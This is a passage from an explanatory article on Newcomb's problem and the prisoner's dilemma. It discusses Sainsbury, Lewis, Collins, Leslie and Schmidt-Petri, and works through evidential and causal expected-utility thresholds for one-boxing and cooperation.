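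From this they build a new argument for two-boxing. The actual value of an option is the value of the result you would get if you chose it. Usually you can't tell which option has the highest actual value. Suppose the middle of three boxes holds $9. One of the other two holds $10 and the other is empty, but you don't know which is which. It is rational to take the $9, even though another box holds more. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, you don't know how much each choice would get you, but you do know that opening both boxes would get you more, and you would still know it after deciding to open both. Spencer and Wells hold that when actual value can guide you in this way, you are rationally required to maximize it.

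A one-boxer who admits that taking both would have paid $1,000 more, as Erica did, will reject this principle too. The argument therefore mostly helps two-boxers justify their own position better. It isn't clear that they need this help, since a strict causal theorist may insist on the extra $5 in the button game, on the grounds that your right hand would have earned more whichever button you press. Spencer and Wells also allow that an ideally rational agent should always choose an option that causally dominates every alternative. Newcomb's problem has only two options, so that weaker principle is enough to support opening both boxes.

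### Which choice Sainsbury favors

Sainsbury reportedly favors opening both boxes, but this is unconfirmed. The publisher's summary of the 2009 chapter stops before he assesses either argument, and so does the summary of his chapter in the 2008 anthology. The review in Times Higher Education mentions his discussion of the prisoner's dilemma but not Newcomb's problem. Fernandes cites the first edition only as an example of a book that discusses the problem in a chapter on rational action.

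These sources leave open how firmly Sainsbury holds his view, which premise he rejects, what he thinks the Predictor's success implies about free choice, and whether he changed his mind between editions. Many two-boxers rely on causal expected utility, but he may not, since Levi and Eells both came to favor taking both boxes for quite different reasons.

If Sainsbury does favor two boxes, he holds the slightly more popular view among philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39.0 percent of respondents favored two boxes, 31.2 percent favored one, and about 30 percent gave some other answer. In the 2009 survey, 31.4 percent favored two boxes and 21.3 percent favored one. Among those who picked a side, support for two boxes therefore fell slightly, from about 60 to 56 percent. Guardian readers preferred one box when Alex Bellos put the problem to them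 in 2016, with 53.5 percent of nearly 32,000 votes for opening only box B.

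## The prisoner's dilemma and its link to Newcomb's problem

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Sainsbury turns to it on page 82 of the third edition, straight after Newcomb's problem.

Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, discusses Sainsbury's treatment but uses his own example. Police have arrested Andrea and Bryan for importing illegal weapons and put them in separate cells. An officer offers both the same terms. If both stay silent, each will serve one year on a minor charge. If only one confesses, that one will go free and the other will serve ten years. If both confess, each will serve five.

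| | Bryan stays silent | Bryan confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea stays silent | 1 year each | Andrea 10 years, Bryan 0 |
| Andrea confesses | Andrea 0 years, Bryan 10 | 5 years each |

Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other prisoner, not the police), and confessing counts as defecting. Andrea saves a year by confessing if Bryan stays silent, and five years if he confesses. Confessing therefore dominates staying silent for her, and the same is true for Bryan. If both follow the dominance principle, they will serve five years each, when they could have served one year each by both staying silent.

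According to Collins, Sainsbury states two assumptions. The first is that each prisoner cares only about getting the shortest possible sentence. This rules out loyalty and guilt, since someone who would rather go to prison than betray a friend would rank the outcomes differently from the ranking in the table. The second is that neither prisoner knows anything about what the other is likely to do, except that the other is rational and equally selfish.

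### Lewis's argument

Nozick's 1969 paper mentioned the resemblance between the two problems and described a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Lewis (1979) went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, arguing that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player.

To show this, he replaces the prison sentences with money. You and another player are in separate places. Each of you can take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the $1,000.

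| | The other player declines | The other player takes |
|---|---|---|
| You decline | $1,000,000 each | You $0, the other $1,001,000 |
| You take | You $1,001,000, the other $0 | $1,000 each |

Your winnings are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The $1,000 corresponds to box A, and the possible million corresponds to box B. The other player's choice replaces the prediction, so B is full if she declines her $1,000 and empty if she takes it. Declining your $1,000 is like one-boxing, and taking it is like two-boxing. She faces the same problem, with your choice as the prediction.

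To answer the objection that the other player isn't predicting anything, Lewis removes, one at a time, the features of the Predictor that make no difference to your decision. The prediction can come before, during or after your choice, as long as you can't affect it. No one has to form a belief about what you will do, either. A computer could run a process that would justify a prediction, and then release the money automatically.

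One process of this kind is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of you in a replica of your situation and sees whether it takes the $1,000. The replica can be a poor one, because the two theories of choice lead to different choices even when the process predicts only slightly better than chance. Lewis says the easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other player.

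Most of these steps are hard to dispute. The argument depends most on the step that allows a poor replica, because Newcomb's problem usually features a superb predictor, whereas the other player may not be much like you.

### When the other player's choice is evidence

The two problems raise the same dispute only if you treat your own choice as good enough evidence of the other player's. Let a be the probability that she takes the $1,000 given that you take yours, and b the probability that she declines given that you decline. The evidential expected utilities are then

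EU_e(declining) = 1,000,000b

EU_e(taking) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − a).

Declining is better when a + b is greater than 1.001, that is, when the average of a and b is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for the boxes. Suppose you think the other player has a 70 percent chance of declining if you decline, but only a 40 percent chance if you take. Declining is then worth $700,000 and taking $401,000, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperating.

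Causal decision theory uses a single probability, q, that the other player declines, whether or not you do, because your choice has no influence on hers. As in Newcomb's problem, taking the money is worth $1,000 more than declining it whatever q is, so you should take it however similar you and the other player are.

If the two choices are independent, your choice is no evidence about hers, and the evidential theory uses the same q. For example, if there is a 55 percent chance that she declines, declining has an expected value of $550,000 and taking has an expected value of $551,000 on both theories. Lewis says one could still call this a version of Newcomb's problem, but the two theories no longer conflict.

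When the choices are correlated, he thinks that people who cooperate because the players are alike and people who one-box because the predictor is reliable hold a single opinion "in two guises". So do people who defect and take both boxes. He held the second opinion himself. (He calls defecting "ratting", he explains, because he considers it rational.)

You could consistently open only box B in Newcomb's problem and still defect against a stranger in the prisoner's dilemma, because the Predictor has always been right about you and the stranger may be very different from you. It is harder to justify taking both boxes but cooperating with a near-perfect replica when only money is at stake, because you would need to explain why a correlation you can't influence matters in one case and not in the other.

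The necessary strength of the correlation also depends on the payoffs. Let m be the probability that Andrea's and Bryan's choices match. Collins calculates that Andrea can expect to serve 5m years if she confesses and 10 − 9m if she stays silent. Silence is therefore better only if m is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. More generally, let r be each prisoner's sentence if both stay silent, p the sentence if both confess, and s the sentence for staying silent alone, with no sentence for confessing alone. Staying silent is better when

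m > s / (s + p − r).

Lewis's game fits the same formula if we count how far each result falls short of the best one, $1,001,000. Then r is 1,000, p is 1,000,000 and s is 1,001,000, so the threshold is again 0.5005. The prisoners' threshold is much higher because confessing saves a prisoner one or five years, which is a lot compared with the four years each saves if both stay silent rather than both confess.

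Some people refuse to trust any intuitions about a story as strange as the one about the boxes. Lewis replies that prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems too, and that they are "deplorably common in real life". He is probably right that the payoffs are common. But many real dilemmas have stakes closer to the prisoners' than to a thousand dollars against a million, and a 71 percent match is a lot to expect from someone you hardly know.

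### How Sainsbury treats the dilemma

Collins reports that Sainsbury considers an expected-utility argument for staying silent and later dismisses it. The argument is that two rational people in the same position will probably make the same choice, so each should choose as though the other will do the same. Collins objects that this treats one prisoner's decision as conditional on the other's, and he credits Sainsbury with observing that the two choices are separate events.

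That sounds like the two-boxer's reasoning, since your choice of boxes and the Predictor's earlier act are also separate events. If this is why Sainsbury rejects the argument for silence, he should also reject the corresponding argument for opening only box B, which fits the report that he favors opening both. But Collins doesn't say whether Sainsbury makes this connection, or whether he thinks a verdict on one problem requires the same verdict on the other. The article's remarks about repeated play are Collins's own, so they aren't evidence of Sainsbury's view either.

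Two separate events can be excellent evidence of each other. The objection that the choices are separate therefore refutes the calculation only if the causal theorist is right that only influence should count.

Collins also argues that a decision to stay silent is unstable. Once Andrea expects Bryan to stay silent with her, she can see that confessing would shorten her sentence by a year. But if she believes that his choice will match hers, she should expect that if she changes her mind, he will confess too and she will serve five years instead of one. The argument works only if she can treat his choice as fixed while she changes hers, which is the point in dispute.

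Sainsbury's second assumption suggests a better objection. All that Andrea knows about Bryan is that he is rational and selfish. If she doesn't yet know which choice is rational, her own conclusion may be good evidence of his. But suppose she already knows that confessing is the rational choice. She should then expect Bryan to confess, and if she stays silent anyway, she learns only that she has been irrational. The correlation between them disappears. So shared rationality can't support the argument for silence unless it is still an open question what rationality requires. (Twins or replicas are different, because they may share their mistakes as well.)

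### Leslie on acting for your double

The philosopher John Leslie accepted Lewis's analogy but thought Lewis drew the wrong conclusion from it. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagines that you walk up to what looks like a huge mirror and touch flesh instead of glass. The universe turns out to be symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure opposite is your double, who does whatever you do. If you throw a stone at a bird, he throws one at the bird on his side. You don't cause his throw, but you can ensure that it happens by throwing your own stone.

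Leslie calls this relation quasi-causation and argues that it is as good as causation for getting things done. He applies it to a prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica of yourself. If you both press a button marked "confess", you get a thousand minutes of freedom. If you both press the other button, you get a million. As in Lewis's game, confessing earns you an extra thousand minutes whatever the replica does. But you have tested the replica with odd movements, and it has copied every one. Leslie thinks it would be absurd to confess.

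He tries to show where the dominance argument goes wrong by replacing the computer with an actor who watches you and copies what you do, with occasional mistakes. The table of payoffs looks the same, and confessing still seems better in both columns. Yet you obviously shouldn't confess, because the actor will almost certainly copy you. Two-boxers can accept this, because your act influences what the actor does. The example shows that the table alone can't justify confessing, but it doesn't show that you also shouldn't confess when you're paired with a replica you can't influence.

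Leslie relies on the conditional that if you were to throw a stone, your double would too. On Gibbard and Harper's reading of such conditionals, your double would still do whatever he actually does, even if that differed from what you did. Two-boxers and one-boxers disagree in the same way about what the Predictor would have done, so the story of the double makes Leslie's reading more vivid but doesn't show that it is the right one for making decisions.

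Leslie would press the cooperative button even if the replica matched his choice only 92 percent of the time, and he would open only one box even if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. He extends the idea to elections, arguing that a Democrat whose vote won't affect the result may still have a reason to vote, because many similar people will tend to decide as he does, though Leslie admits that some of them will be Republicans.

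He holds, however, that you can quasi-cause behavior that has causes similar to those of your own, but not the causes themselves. If a gene causes both smoking and a disease, your smoking doesn't quasi-cause your identical twin to fall ill. This lets him cooperate with a replica without having to give up cigarettes in the medical case.

This limit makes it unclear what Leslie should say about a single choice between the boxes. A predictor might run a replica of you and base the prediction on the replica's behavior, which your choice can quasi-cause. But if the predictor scans your brain for a trait that leads people to open only one box, the prediction is based on a cause of your behavior, and under Leslie's rule your choice doesn't seem able to quasi-cause that. Sainsbury's statement of the problem doesn't specify the Predictor's method. The professor in Leslie's example uses a computer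 model, so Leslie doesn't have to address the brain scan.

### Repeated play

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Christoph Schmidt-Petri (2005) accepts Lewis's parallel and applies a result from game theory to it. He concludes that one-boxers are right if you will face the problem an indefinite number of times, but that causal decision theorists are right to open both boxes if you will face it only once.

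Lewis's game shows why repetition matters. Suppose the other player plays tit-for-tat, declining the $1,000 in the first round and then copying your previous choice. If you take the $1,000 once and then go back to declining, you gain $1,000 now and lose $1,000,000 in the next round, if there is one. Let d be the probability of another round. Your expected loss is $1,000,000d, so you should decline whenever d is above 0.001.

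The number of rounds has to be indefinite because players who knew which round was last would treat it as a single game and defect. That would leave no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Collins thinks that many real dilemmas, such as a price war between neighboring gas stations, are repeated, and that selfish people can therefore have good reasons to cooperate in them.

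But these are causal reasons. Your choice today influences what the other player does tomorrow, so a causal theorist will cooperate as well. The same reasoning applies to the boxes only if your choices influence later predictions. If the Predictor relied on your record, opening both boxes today would make him less likely to fill B next time. But if he examined your brain afresh before each game, your choices might not affect his later predictions, and a causal theorist could then open both boxes every time.

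In Sainsbury's version you choose only once, so by Schmidt-Petri's proposal you should open both boxes. One-boxers have little reason to accept this, because the game-theoretic argument for defecting in a single round is the dominance argument again, and the Predictor's record is just as impressive if you play once. The proposal may help explain why one-boxing is appealing, since a reputation for cooperating is often useful in everyday life. It doesn't explain why someone who knows there will be no second game should ignore such strong evidence about what is in box B.
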